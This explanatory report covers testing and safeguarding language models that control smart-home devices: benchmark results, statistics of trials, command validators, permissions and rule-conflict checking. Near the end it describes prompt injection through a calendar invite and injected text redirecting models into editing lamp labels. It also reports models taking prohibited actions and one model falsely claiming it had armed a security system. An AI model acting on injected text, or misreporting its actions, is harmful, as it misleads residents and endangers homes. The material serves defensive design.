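In September, *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests such as "turn that off", spoken while pointing. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the requested result in 73.4% of cases, compared with 82.3% for people. The model succeeded in 81.0% of cases when the speaker named the device, but in only 57.3% when it had to work out whose room "my room" was. A test set for a shared home should therefore include the same request from different residents.

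*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November for newer models, including Sonnet 5 and Astra. All six models controlled a robot and connected devices in a simulated house and could investigate an alarm through the house's cameras or the robot's. The same smoke alarm could mean that a pan was overheating or already on fire, that someone was cooking normally, or that the sensor was faulty.

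Astra did best, completing 12 of 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all six models, 122 of 240 attempts failed. In 42 of these, the model did something the task prohibited, and in 16 it failed to intervene when necessary. Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna 6 usually turned off the stove or water within one simulated second of an alarm. They sent 39 of their 40 shutoff commands before taking a picture.

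Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, took no prohibited action in the main tests, but it made only one of 20 required emergency calls in that house and never shut off a real leak.

ElMallah and colleagues count turning off the stove during normal cooking as a failure because the robot could have looked first. Some owners would disagree because they would accept an interrupted meal if it meant stopping a fire early. They would need to change the scoring to reflect how much harm each mistake would do in their home.

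### Harmless and dangerous failures

A success rate gives every failure the same weight. The following mistakes each count as one failure:

| Mistake | Source | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Putting quotation marks around a fan setting | Li and colleagues | None, if software removes them |
| Omitting the target temperature from a water-heater command, which the simulator rejects | *SMH-Bench* | The water stays cold |
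| Turning off the stove while someone is cooking | ElMallah and colleagues | A delayed meal |
| Operating the heat pump in the wrong room | Seo and colleagues | Wasted energy, or overheating if a vulnerable person is there |
| Not calling the emergency services during a fire | ElMallah and colleagues | Injury or death |

*ADMITBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of general tests for AI agents, most of which measure whether the agent finishes its task, not whether each proposed action is acceptable. *SMH-Bench* groups errors by technical cause, such as a missing value, so an owner cannot tell from its 14.8% failure rate for Gemini how often the model would do something dangerous.

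The tester should use the hazard analysis to label each failure as harmless, inconvenient or dangerous, and report the dangerous ones separately for each device. For example, one model might complete 95 of 100 requests but unlock the door by mistake in one of its five failures, while another completes 85 and refuses the other 15. The second would be the better choice for a home where the model could control the lock.

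### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing dangerously on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound can be turned into a yearly figure for a home that gives 50 commands a day, or 18,250 a year:

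| Clean trials | Upper bound on dangerous failures | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 550 |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 91 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 18 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | about 1.8 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. If one dangerous failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 47,000 trials to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Correcting the prompt and deleting the failure from the record would be misleading, because the changed system needs a new test with new requests.

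The yearly figures assume every command carries the same risk. If only one command a day could affect the door, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one mistake every 27 years on average. But a model with access to the lock might misuse it while answering a request about the lights. Removing the unlock command from the model's tools is much easier than running 30,000 trials to show that it almost never makes that mistake.

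### Repeated runs and reworded requests

One pass through a test set can hide inconsistent behaviour. In HomeLoop, Sonnet 5 completed 10 tasks in one run and 12 in the other, but only 8 in both. Astra completed the same 12 each time. Two runs can reveal some inconsistency but are too few to measure it well.

Even a high success rate can frustrate someone who makes the same request every day. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has only a 48% chance of getting through a week without a failure. The tester should repeat important requests at least ten times and report the share of requests that succeed on every attempt, as well as the average success rate.

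People also phrase the same request in different ways. *SMH-Bench* includes clear, casual and messy versions of simple commands. In one, the speaker first names the bedroom sensor, then says "no, wait, the living-room sensor". A household can collect its own examples, including likely transcription errors such as "heating" for "eating".

Reworded versions of one task are not fully independent trials, because a model that misunderstands one version is likely to misunderstand others. A common correction for the effective number of trials is:

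effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each task and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 for independent outcomes to 1 for identical ones. If 600 trials consist of 60 tasks in ten versions each and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 109 independent trials. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 2.8% instead of 0.5%. Adding rewordings helps find mistakes, but adding new tasks reduces the uncertainty more.

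### What simulators leave out

Seo and colleagues simplified the physics of their simulated home. Without heating or cooling, a room's temperature returns to a fixed baseline with a time constant of 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. The leaky and well-insulated bedrooms in the hazard analysis had time constants of two hours and 40 hours, respectively. The simulator can show whether a model chose the right heater, but it would need new settings to predict whether a particular bedroom will stay warm overnight.

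Real devices also fail in ways a simulator may not include. In *SMH-Bench*, a valid command immediately updates the device's recorded state, so a damper cannot jam and a lock cannot lose its connection. The tester should add such faults, for example by making a simulated lock accept a command to close but stay open.

ElMallah and colleagues pause their simulated house while the model prepares an answer. When they replayed the tests with the recorded delays, one result changed because more than 60 litres of water leaked before the model shut off the supply. The replay kept every action the same, so it could not show whether a model would have acted differently as the leak worsened.

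Results from one home may not apply to another. In ten additional simulated homes, Gemma 4 31B completed 42.0% of tasks, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It took a prohibited action in 15 attempts in the additional homes, after taking none in the main tests. In seven of the eight homes with the cooking task, the model turned off the stove while the resident was using it.

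### Trial operation without control

The next step is to give the model real requests and live readings without letting it operate any devices. Software records each command the model proposes, while the existing controls or the residents continue to run the home. The model's account should have permission to read device states but not change them, so that a proposed command cannot take effect if the recording software fails.

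A reviewer then compares each proposal with what the home needed at the time. The existing controller may have been wrong, so a proposal that disagrees with it needs a closer look but isn't necessarily a mistake. The record should include the full prompt and the device states, because the reviewer cannot otherwise tell whether the model made a mistake or received an outdated reading.

Some models need the result of one command before they can choose the next. For these, the recording software can send each command to a dummy device, which exists only as a program, and pass the reply back to the model. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Home Assistant test system that combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a light, and left out critical devices. A similar setup would suit the first live trial.

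Trial operation can't show how a model in a control loop responds to the effects of its own actions. If the model proposes too much cooling at noon but the old controller runs the building, the temperature at 12:10 reflects the old controller's choice, and the reviewer never sees how the model would have responded to a floor it had made too cold. A control loop therefore needs tests in a realistic building simulation, followed by a limited live trial on equipment that can do little harm.

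At 50 requests a day, a two-month trial covers about 3,000 requests. Reaching 30,000 would take 600 days in one home, and the provider might replace the model before then. A trial of a few months is more useful for finding unexpected mistakes, especially if it includes cold weather, guests and an internet failure. When a new model version arrives, the owner can test it without letting it control any devices while the approved version continues to operate the home.

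## Checking each command before a device acts

A model that did well in testing can still issue a wrong command. A command validator is fixed code that accepts or rejects each of the model's commands before it reaches a device. The validator always gives the same result for the same command and device states, and no wording in a request can change its rules.

A command check can only block mistakes that someone has described in a rule. Most of the work is therefore deciding which rules to write, and the hazard analysis is the best place to start.

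### Six checks

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartIntent*, describe a building system that checks each command's format, device, action and value before passing it on. A building also needs rules about what other devices are doing, how fast a setting may change and who is asking:

| Check | What the code tests | A command it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The command has every required field, in the right form | A heating command with no temperature |
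| Device and setting | The device exists and has this setting | Lowering blinds in a room without any |
| Value | The value is allowed and in the right unit | 72 °C for a room |
| State and interlocks | The action is safe given the state of other devices | Heating a duct while its fan is off |
| Rate of change | The setting hasn't moved too far in a short time | Raising a room from 18 to 24 °C in one step |
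| Permission | The person or program behind the request may do this | A visitor unlocking the front door |

*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) splits the device check into three steps. The code confirms that the home has the room, that the room currently contains the device, and that the device can do what the command requires. The second step needs current information because people move devices and connections fail.

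Units need particular care. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to "raise the temperature to 72" and sends 72 to a device that expects degrees Celsius. Yang's system gives each setting a unit and a permitted range and shows both to the model. The range check would reject 72 °C in a bedroom, but it would accept a heater timer of 30 on a device that counts in hours and allows up to 48, even if the speaker meant 30 minutes. Making the model send the unit with the number is safer, because the code can then convert the value or reject it.

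The state check includes interlocks, which are fixed conditions that prevent an action while another state holds. These depend on sensor readings, which can be old or inaccurate. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, describes a warehouse robot with an outdated map. Its proposed route passes the safety check because the check uses the same map. A cautious rule allows an action *a* only if it would be safe in every state that the readings leave possible:

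max c(a, s) ≤ 0, over every state s in U

Here U is the set of possible states, and c is positive when the action breaks the rule. Suppose a duct heater needs an airflow of at least 0.5 m³ per second, and the sensor reads 0.55 with an error of up to 0.1. The true airflow could be as low as 0.45, which makes c = 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the validator blocks the heater. An old reading widens the range of possible states. After several seconds without a new airflow reading, the validator should treat the fan as stopped.

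A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If a room's target can rise by 2 °C every half hour, going from 18 to 24 °C takes an hour. The code must compare each new target with all the targets from the previous half hour, or the model could make the same jump through several small commands. The limit should never delay a command that turns a heater off.

None of this replaces separate safety devices, such as the duct heater's own airflow switch.

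### One command, step by step

This pseudocode applies the checks to a group of commands that the model proposes together:

```
check(commands, home, source, approvals):
    after = copy of home.state
    questions = empty list

    for c in commands:
        if c lacks a device, setting, value or unit:   REJECT "format"
        if home has no such device or setting:         REJECT "unknown"
        if c.value and c.unit are not permitted:       REJECT "value"
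        after[c.device, c.setting] = c.value

    for rule in rules about the devices in commands:
        if rule relies on an old reading:              REJECT "old reading"
        if after breaks rule:
            if rule.response is ASK:  add rule to questions
            else:                     REJECT rule.name

    for c in commands:
        if recent change + this change > limit(c):     REJECT "too fast"
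        if source has no right to do c:                REJECT "permission"
        if c needs confirmation:      add c to questions

    if approvals do not cover questions:               ASK questions
    ACCEPT all commands
```

The variable `after` holds the state the home would be in if every command worked. REJECT, ASK and ACCEPT each end the check. Confirmation comes last so that nobody has to approve a command that another rule would block.

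Suppose someone in the meeting room says "warm this place up quickly". The target is 19 °C, and the model proposes:

```
{"device": "meeting_room_heating", "setting": "target",
 "value": 23, "unit": "celsius"}
```

The command has all four fields, the room has heating with a target temperature, and 23 °C is within the permitted 18–24 °C. The ventilation fan is running, and its airflow reading is two seconds old. But the command fails the rate check because it would raise the target by 4 °C, and the limit is 2 °C in half an hour. If the model sends a new command for 21 °C, that command passes the rate check. The speaker is a staff member allowed to adjust this room, and a target of 21 °C needs no confirmation, so the validator accepts the new command.

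If the fan had been off, the validator would have rejected both versions at the interlock.

### Hewitt's gatekeeper

Hewitt tested a validator called a gatekeeper as part of the local voice assistant. A laptop played 390 recorded commands to a microphone 40 cm away, some with music, television or household activity in the background. One program turned the speech into text, and Qwen2.5 14B, compressed to fit on the same graphics card, proposed changes to the devices, which were small lights standing in for real appliances.

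The gatekeeper compares each proposed change with a file that Hewitt wrote by hand for the home. The file lists every device, its settings, and the options or range of numbers that each setting accepts. These were the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcription accuracy | 88.96% |
| Model chose the correct devices | 89.23% |
| Model chose the correct values | 78.46% |
| Gatekeeper intervened | 9.23% |
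| Valid outcome, end to end | 82.05% |
| Delay after the speaker finished | 2.71 seconds |

Hewitt classified 35 of the interventions:

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option the setting doesn't have | 16 | "Locked" for a window that can only be open or closed |
| Invented setting | 12 | "Pause" for a smart speaker |
| Number out of range | 5 | 95 °C for an air conditioner that accepts 14–35 °C |
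| Invented device | 2 | A guest-room window |

The figures don't quite match, because 9.23% of 390 is 36, and the thesis doesn't explain the missing case.

A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model had a slightly lower intervention rate of 7.69%. Hewitt suggests that such errors may not decrease as models grow. However, the larger model proposed changes more often, so it had more chances to make errors. The gatekeeper intervened in about 11% of the larger model's proposals and 10% of the smaller model's, and this difference is too small to show a trend.

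The 82.05% figure means that 320 commands ended correctly and 70 did not. Before scoring, Hewitt removed any action that the home couldn't carry out from the expected result, and counted a blocked command as no action. A command to open a window that doesn't exist could therefore count as correct if nothing happened. The gatekeeper intervened in only 36 commands, so at least 34 of the wrong outcomes occurred without any intervention. In those cases, the model may have done nothing when it should have acted, changed the wrong device, or chosen a wrong value that the file permits. Hewitt doesn't report how many were of each kind.

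### What the gatekeeper can guarantee

The gatekeeper can guarantee only that no device will receive a value the file forbids, provided that the code is correct and every command passes through it. This is narrower than Hewitt's claim that the gatekeeper "guarantees safety" because its rules are fixed.

The file for the test home permits heating at 35 °C, turning off the security camera, and unlocking both the front door and the garage. Each of these could be reasonable at times, but 35 °C would be dangerous in a nursery. All 35 classified interventions involved an unknown device or setting, or a value that wasn't permitted. The gatekeeper had no rules about combinations of devices, rates of change or who was speaking. Hewitt's thesis leaves combination rules and user permissions for future work, but a "verifiably safe" system would need them.

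The gatekeeper also checks each part of a command separately, so it can approve one part and block another. This keeps a single error from blocking a long request, but it can also create a hazard. Suppose the model asks to set a ventilation fan to "medium" and turn on a duct heater, but the fan accepts only numbers. The gatekeeper would block the fan setting and approve the heater, which could then run without airflow. The pseudocode above avoids this by accepting or rejecting the whole group.

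*LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a check against a list of permitted values can miss. Four small models answered requests for a smart building, and a fixed validator accepted 511 of the 620 answers. Of those, 277 differed from the reference answer on at least one measure. Some of the 277 may have been acceptable alternatives, and models with 2 to 9 billion parameters make more mistakes than the best ones available now. But however good the model is, a validator that checks only whether a command is possible cannot detect whether the user wanted it.

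### The garage that stayed unlocked

Such a validator would miss a command that uses an accepted value but contradicts its stated purpose. In an earlier test without the gatekeeper, Hewitt's model produced an answer that described guarding the home but set the garage to "unlocked". Every part of that command would have passed the gatekeeper, because its file accepts both "locked" and "unlocked" for the garage.

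The garage was already unlocked before the request and the model left it open, so a rule that looks for a change from locked to unlocked would find none. Many programs also drop commands that change nothing, so they could discard the garage command before any confirmation rule checked it. The resident would hear that the home was secure and go to bed with the garage open.

The rule has to test the state of the home after the command:

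> If a command locks an outside door or turns on the security camera, every outside door must be locked afterwards. Otherwise, ask the resident.

In this case, `after` would show the camera on, the front door locked and the garage unlocked. The software would tell the resident that the garage was still unlocked and offer to lock it. Without the first half of the rule, the software would require locked doors after every command, so it would block a request for a bedroom lamp whenever the garage was unlocked. The software will sometimes ask a needless question, such as when someone locks the front door while working in the garage, but answering takes a second.

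Even this rule would not prevent the error in another of Hewitt's examples. Asked to "enable arming in the flat", the model turned on an alarm clock and said it had armed the home security system. The command to the clock doesn't involve a lock or a camera, and the clock's settings are all permitted. The best protection is to have the security system itself report whether it is armed, instead of relying on the model's reply.

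### Reject, adjust, retry or ask

When a command fails a check, the software can respond in several ways:

| Response | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the command | Broken interlocks, missing permission | Doing nothing may also cause harm |
| Clip the value to the nearest permitted one | Small excesses in comfort settings | The device acts on a value nobody chose |
| Return the error to the model | Wrong format or setting name | Delay, or a different wrong command that passes |
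| Ask the user | Missing information, serious actions | Nobody answers, or someone approves without reading |

Rejecting a command that fails a check is the simplest response and should be the default. But rejection can cause harm. For example, rejecting a command to turn on the heating during a frost leaves the room cold. In such cases, the local controller should keep its last approved setpoint, or a fallback controller should take over.

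Clipping a value to the nearest one the device allows is quick and keeps the system working. Hewitt suggests it as a possible improvement, but it can be dangerous. In the thesis's own example of an air conditioner set to 95, clipping would set it to 35 °C, the top of its range. That equals 95 °F, so it might be what the speaker wanted. But if the speaker had said "25" and the software had misheard, the room would become dangerously hot. Clipping from 24.5 to 24 °C is reasonable, but a value far outside the range is a sign of an error, and the software should reject it or ask the speaker.

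Automatically correcting names is risky for the same reason. Hewitt proposes matching a slightly wrong device name to the closest real one, such as "living room lamp" for "living room light", but the test home has both, so the correction could control the wrong device. For windows, Hewitt also treats "locked" as a slight error for "closed", but a program that changed "unlocked" to "open" could leave a ground-floor window open at night.

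Returning the error gives the model a chance to correct itself. Liu and colleagues allowed one extra attempt after a failed check. Out of about 620 answers, this produced 27 more with the correct action and values, and it didn't lower the totals on their other measures. But with the largest model, running on a laptop, the average wait for an ordinary request was 29.6 seconds with retries and 22.3 seconds in a separate run without them.

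Retries also give a wrong command more chances to pass. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful command that the validator accepts, three attempts raise the chance to almost 3%. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), which uses a similar loop for robot movements, therefore limits the number of failed attempts. Liu and colleagues also normally require a corrected command to keep the same device and action. Without this rule, a model told that a window cannot lock might try to lock the front door instead.

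Asking the user a question helps only when the answer could make the request possible. Liu and colleagues distinguish requests that the home could carry out if it had more information from requests that no device can carry out. In the first case, such as when the user hasn't said which of two lamps to turn on, the system should ask. In the second, it should refuse and explain why. Asking what humidity the user wants in a room without a humidifier would waste their time.

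### Rule languages such as AgentSpec

Someone has to write the validator's rules, and ordinary program code is hard for a facilities manager or an electrician to review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for this purpose. A rule states which event triggers it, which conditions to check and what to do if they are all true. The garage rule could look like this:

```
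rule @secure_all_doors
trigger
    lock_door_or_turn_on_camera
check
    outside_door_unlocked_afterwards
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec intercepts the model's planned action before it runs. A rule can stop the task, ask the user, run a fixed action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. The last option is the weakest because it relies on a language model to correct a language model's mistake. A programmer must also write the code that checks each condition. In this example, `outside_door_unlocked_afterwards` needs a list of the outside doors and a reliable way to read their states.

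Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that controls a robot in a simulated household. They wrote 12 rules by hand for a set of 250 risky tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. One rule, which stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that shouldn't get wet, covered 96 of the tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out 29% of the tasks that could cause a fire and 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous task in any of the ten categories.

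The rules also interfered with some harmless tasks, and the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions added little delay, since it took about a millisecond and an average task took almost ten seconds.

The experiment's result of zero is impressive and supports the claim that AgentSpec can enforce a good rule. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's own hazards, and a real home will contain hazards that nobody has described. The experiment doesn't show whether an owner will think of all the rules a building needs.

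In the same study, rules written by a model missed some dangers and blocked some safe actions. OpenAI's o1, which is now old, wrote rules with a reported precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that were justified, and recall the share of dangerous cases caught, so by these figures the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. But the paper elsewhere describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, so the exact rates are uncertain. One rule failed to stop a kettle full of wine from being put on a stove, and another banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A person who knows the building should therefore review every rule that a model writes.

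*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) states the conditions under which this kind of checking can provide a guarantee. The validator must always give the same decision for the same input, an accepted command must always lead to the same action, every change must go through the validator, and the validator must have complete information. The paper's prototype manages cloud computers, where software can come close to meeting these conditions. Buildings routinely fail to meet them, for example when a damper jams, a resident turns a dial by hand, or a manufacturer's app changes a setting by bypassing the validator.

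He and Yu also describe two newer systems. Pro2Guard estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes before it gets there. The Open Agent Passport checks each action against written policies and keeps a signed record of the decision. Both extend rule-based checking, but someone must still identify the unsafe states or write the policies.

An owner can reasonably expect a rule language to prevent a particular action whenever the rule's trigger fires and its conditions are calculated from correct readings, which is useful for heaters and locks. Stored automation rules need further checks because they can conflict with one another.

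### Who may command a device

A command can pass every technical check and still come from someone with no right to give it. Untrusted text is anything the model reads, such as an email, web page or meeting invitation, that doesn't come from a person entitled to command the devices. Speech can be untrusted too, because a microphone also picks up the television and a stranger outside an open window.

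According to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025), researchers got Google's assistant to operate home devices through text it read. Google reported fixes that included asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

Filters can look for suspicious text, but a model receives instructions and information as one sequence of words and can confuse them. It is more reliable to treat the problem as one of permission. The question is then who asked for the action, which fixed code can answer if it keeps track of where each request came from. A simple set of rights for a home might be:

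| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Resident using their own unlocked phone | Control most devices, with confirmation for serious actions |
| Unidentified voice in a room | Control that room's lights, and its temperature from 18 to 24 °C |
| Guest's phone | Control the guest room |
| Email, calendar entry or web page | Supply information only |

The last row requires separating reading from acting. For the meeting room that warms up before people arrive, one call to the model reads the invitations but has no access to devices. It can return only a start time, an end time and a number of people, and fixed code checks that each is plausible. A separate program then uses those values to schedule the heating. An outsider who sends a false invitation might get an empty room heated for an hour, but they couldn't get a door unlocked, because the model call that reads the invitation has no way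 to pass on such an instruction.

Some requests, such as "read my messages and do what the plumber says", need both kinds of access. The system should treat the plumber's message as untrusted and stop the model from unlocking doors for the rest of that session. The resident can still unlock the door with a new request.

Yang's protocol enforces narrow rights by having each session carry a signed token, a short digital record that lists what the session may do, such as "door.unlock", and when that permission expires. The program between the model and the device checks the token on every call. The model can't add a right to its own token because any change would invalidate the signature.

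Yang tested the protocol with a smart lamp and five language models. In one group of prompts, the models made 138 attempts to restart the lamp in sessions that didn't have the right to do so. The protocol blocked all 138, while two versions of a common protocol without such rights blocked none. The perfect score is unsurprising because the code compares each action with a list. For the same reason, the result should carry over to newer models better than results from tests of how well a model resists being misled.

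The protocol was less effective when the session already had the permission an attacker wanted to misuse. Yang recorded 160 calls from another group of prompts, which contained text intended to redirect the models. Seven were attempts to restart the lamp, and the protocol blocked them all. The other 153 were attempts to put the inserted text into the lamp's label, which the session was allowed to edit, and 35 of those got through. In an earlier run with fewer calls, adding limits on the length and form of the text raised the share blocked from 30% to 50%. Hewitt's file has a similar weakness, because it accepts any text as the title of something to play.

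Permissions should therefore be as narrow as the task allows. An assistant that reports whether the front door is locked needs permission only to read the lock's state. If the same session can also unlock the door, one misleading sentence may be enough to make the assistant unlock it.

### Confirming locks, heat and openings

The model can misunderstand a request, so it may try to unlock a door for a resident who has the right to unlock it but didn't ask to. In most homes, the system needs fresh confirmation before unlocking an outside door, opening a window, gate or garage door, or heating beyond the normal range or while nobody is there. Turning a heater down or closing a water valve usually shouldn't require confirmation, because a delay could do more harm than the action.

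An approval is fresh if it covers only one command and expires soon afterwards, perhaps after a minute. A "yes" from earlier in the conversation doesn't count, and neither does a general instruction such as "always let deliveries in". Residents who want to let a courier in can give them a single-use code.

The model must have no part in the approval. Fixed code should write the approval question from the command itself and read the user's answer directly from a button on a phone or wall panel. If the approval went through the model, untrusted text could cause it to produce the "yes" as well as the command. For a lock, a spoken answer is weak evidence that an authorized person approved the command, unless the system has another way to identify the speaker.

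The question should show what will change and anything relevant that will stay the same. For the garage, it might read "Lock the front door and leave the garage unlocked?" Some devices can also do a dry run, in which they report the expected result of a command without carrying it out. Yang recommends this before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door. This prediction may be wrong if the device has a faulty sensor.

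The validator must repeat its checks after the resident answers, because conditions may have changed. For example, the fan may have stopped during the 50 seconds someone took to approve extra heating. Silence should count as a refusal, but the system must leave other ways to act. The home needs a key safe or a trusted neighbour who can open the door, so that an ambulance crew doesn't have to wait for a resident who can't reach the phone.

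The system should make small changes to comfort settings without asking, so that its questions stay rare enough for residents to pay attention to them. During a trial, the owner can test whether people still read the questions by occasionally asking a resident to approve a harmless but obviously wrong command, such as turning on a lamp in an empty room. A resident who approves it could also approve unlocking the door for a stranger, so the system needs fewer questions or a stronger safeguard on the door.

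## Checking the automation rules and schedules a model writes

A heating rule that a model writes in July may not turn on the heater until November, when the house is empty and the residents have forgotten the rule. By then, the home may have other rules that affect the same room. A stored rule therefore needs to be checked when the model writes it and each time it runs.

Samsung uses this approach in a commercial product, the Pet Care Assistant, which it added to its SmartThings platform in September 2026 (Jang, 2026, *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations*). A language model writes each rule in a simplified form, and fixed code translates the rule into the platform's format and checks it against the device's specifications. No rule runs until the user presses "Start care". The platform's ordinary software then runs the rules without the model.

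In tests on 100 requests, this method was right 98% of the time on average, compared with 85% when the same model wrote the platform's format directly. Jang's test compares each rule with an expected answer, so it doesn't measure how rules affect one another. A home with 30 rules has 435 pairs that might conflict. If 2% of rules are wrong and the errors are independent, that home also has a 45% chance of having at least one wrong rule.

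When the assistant can't build one rule in a plan, it leaves that rule out and keeps the others. If one rule starts a heater and another stops it, the user could end up with only the rule that starts it. Software should accept or reject such pairs together.

### Common faults

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory actions | Two rules send opposite commands to one device | Blinds close at sunset and open when someone comes home, and someone comes home at sunset |
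| Unwanted triggering | One rule's effect sets off another | A heater warms a room until a rule opens the window |
| Disabling | One rule stops another from working | An energy-saving rule turns off the plug that powers a security camera |
| Loop | Rules keep undoing each other's actions | A window and a heating system take turns all day |
| Wrong time | An action comes after the situation has changed | A curling iron turns on after its owner has left |
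| Missing end condition | An action starts and nothing stops it | A fan heater turns on below 18 °C and no rule turns it off |

*Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) explains that contradictory commands can leave a device in an unpredictable state because the result depends on their order and timing. Unwanted triggering, where one rule sets off another, is harder to spot. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes two ways this can happen. A rule can change a device that another rule watches, or it can change something in the room that the other rule's sensor measures. Comparing the two rules is enough to find the first kind, but finding the second also requires knowing how devices affect the room, for example, that a heater raises the temperature.

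*TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) gives the example of two rules for a curling iron. One turns it on some minutes after its owner arrives, and the other turns it off when the owner leaves. If the owner leaves before the delay ends, the "off" command comes first and the iron then heats up in an empty home. The platform can also cause delays, and the paper cites delays of up to 15 minutes on IFTTT, a service that links devices and apps.

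People also make these mistakes. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug in such rules, some caused by wrong expectations about what a rule will do. A resident who reviews a model's faulty rule may therefore misread it and approve it.

### A window and a heater that undo each other

Suppose a living room has three rules:

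1. When carbon dioxide rises above 1,000 parts per million (ppm), open the window.
2. When the window opens, stop the heating.
3. When the room falls below 20 °C, close the window and restart the heating.

Two people sitting in a 60 m³ room with the window shut raise the carbon dioxide level by about 10 ppm a minute. Assume that an open window lowers it by 50 ppm a minute and cools the room by 0.5 °C a minute. With the window shut, the heating warms the room by 0.25 °C a minute until it reaches 21 °C.

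| Minute | Carbon dioxide | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ppm | 21 °C | The window opens and the heating stops |
| 2 | 900 ppm | 20 °C | The window closes and the heating restarts |
| 6 | 940 ppm | 21 °C | The room reaches its target |
| 12 | 1,000 ppm | 21 °C | The window opens and the heating stops |

The cycle repeats every 12 minutes, or 40 times in eight hours, and the carbon dioxide never falls below 900 ppm. A validator that checks one command at a time would find nothing wrong, because each command is reasonable and the heating never runs while the window is open.

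A minimum hold time slows the cycle. Once the window opens, it stays open for at least five minutes, and once it closes, it stays closed for at least 20. The rules also need an order of priority for when they disagree:

1. Someone presses the window's switch.
2. The room is below 17 °C, so the window closes.
3. The hold time has not ended, so the window stays where it is.
4. Carbon dioxide is above 1,000 ppm, so the window opens.
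5. The room is below 20 °C, so the window closes.

The heating now stops whenever the window opens and restarts whenever it closes, including when someone closes it by hand.

| Minute | Carbon dioxide | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ppm | 21 °C | The window opens and the heating stops |
| 2 | 900 ppm | 20 °C | The hold time keeps the window open |
| 5 | 750 ppm | 18.5 °C | The window closes and the heating restarts |
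| 15 | 850 ppm | 21 °C | The room reaches its target |
| 30 | 1,000 ppm | 21 °C | The window opens and the heating stops |

The window now opens 16 times in eight hours and the air gets fresher, but the room briefly cools to 18.5 °C. A household with a frail resident might prefer to run a ventilation fan.

The repair can fail because many platforms run a rule only at the moment its trigger becomes true. The room falls below 20 °C at minute 2, while the hold time blocks the rule. When the hold ends at minute 5, the room is already below 20 °C, so the rule doesn't run. The window would then stay open until the room reached 17 °C at minute 8. To prevent this, the software has to check the temperature again when the hold time ends.

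If ten guests arrive, they would produce carbon dioxide five times as fast, and the window could not keep the room both fresh and warm, whatever the order of priority. The system should tell the residents that it cannot do both.

### Searching for a bad sequence of events

Tracing rules by hand covers one sequence of events at a time. In model checking, a program explores every sequence that a simplified description of the system allows. The "model" is that description, not a language model.

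Suppose the owner wants to be sure that the heater never runs while the house is empty. The house has two rules:

- **Rule A.** When the room falls below 18 °C, turn on the heater.
- **Rule B.** When the last person leaves, turn off the heater.

The first step is to list the states the house can be in. The house is occupied or empty, the room is warm or cold, and the heater is on or off, which gives eight possible states. Rules and outside events, such as someone leaving, change the house's state.

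The second step is to write the property as a formula:

G ¬(house empty ∧ heater on)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The program then starts from a normal state and follows each possible event until it reaches a state that breaks the property or has no new states to explore. Here it finds a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation:

| Step | House | Room | Heater |
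|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Occupied | Warm | Off |
| The last person leaves, and rule B sends "off" | Empty | Warm | Off |
| The room cools | Empty | Cold | Off |
| Rule A runs | Empty | Cold | **On** |

The obvious repair is to let rule A run only if someone is home. But if rule A also has a two-minute delay and checks for people only at the start, a second search would find the curling-iron problem. Someone can leave during the delay, and the heater then turns on after rule B has turned it off. Yu and Liu therefore describe a rule as having two sets of conditions:

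(trigger, conditions at the start) → delay → (conditions before acting, action)

Putting "someone is home" in the second set fixes the fault.

A counterexample may also show that the property is wrong. An empty house sometimes needs heat to keep its pipes from freezing. Yu and Liu list a property that forbids turning on the heater in a cold, empty home, followed by one that requires it. Both could make sense at different temperatures, so an owner might allow heating in an empty house only below 5 °C.

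The formula may not match the sentence it came from, either. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li and colleagues write that the heater should be off when the room is too warm and nobody is home, but their formula requires it to be off when either condition is true. Someone should compare the sentence with the formula before relying on the result, especially if a language model wrote the formula.

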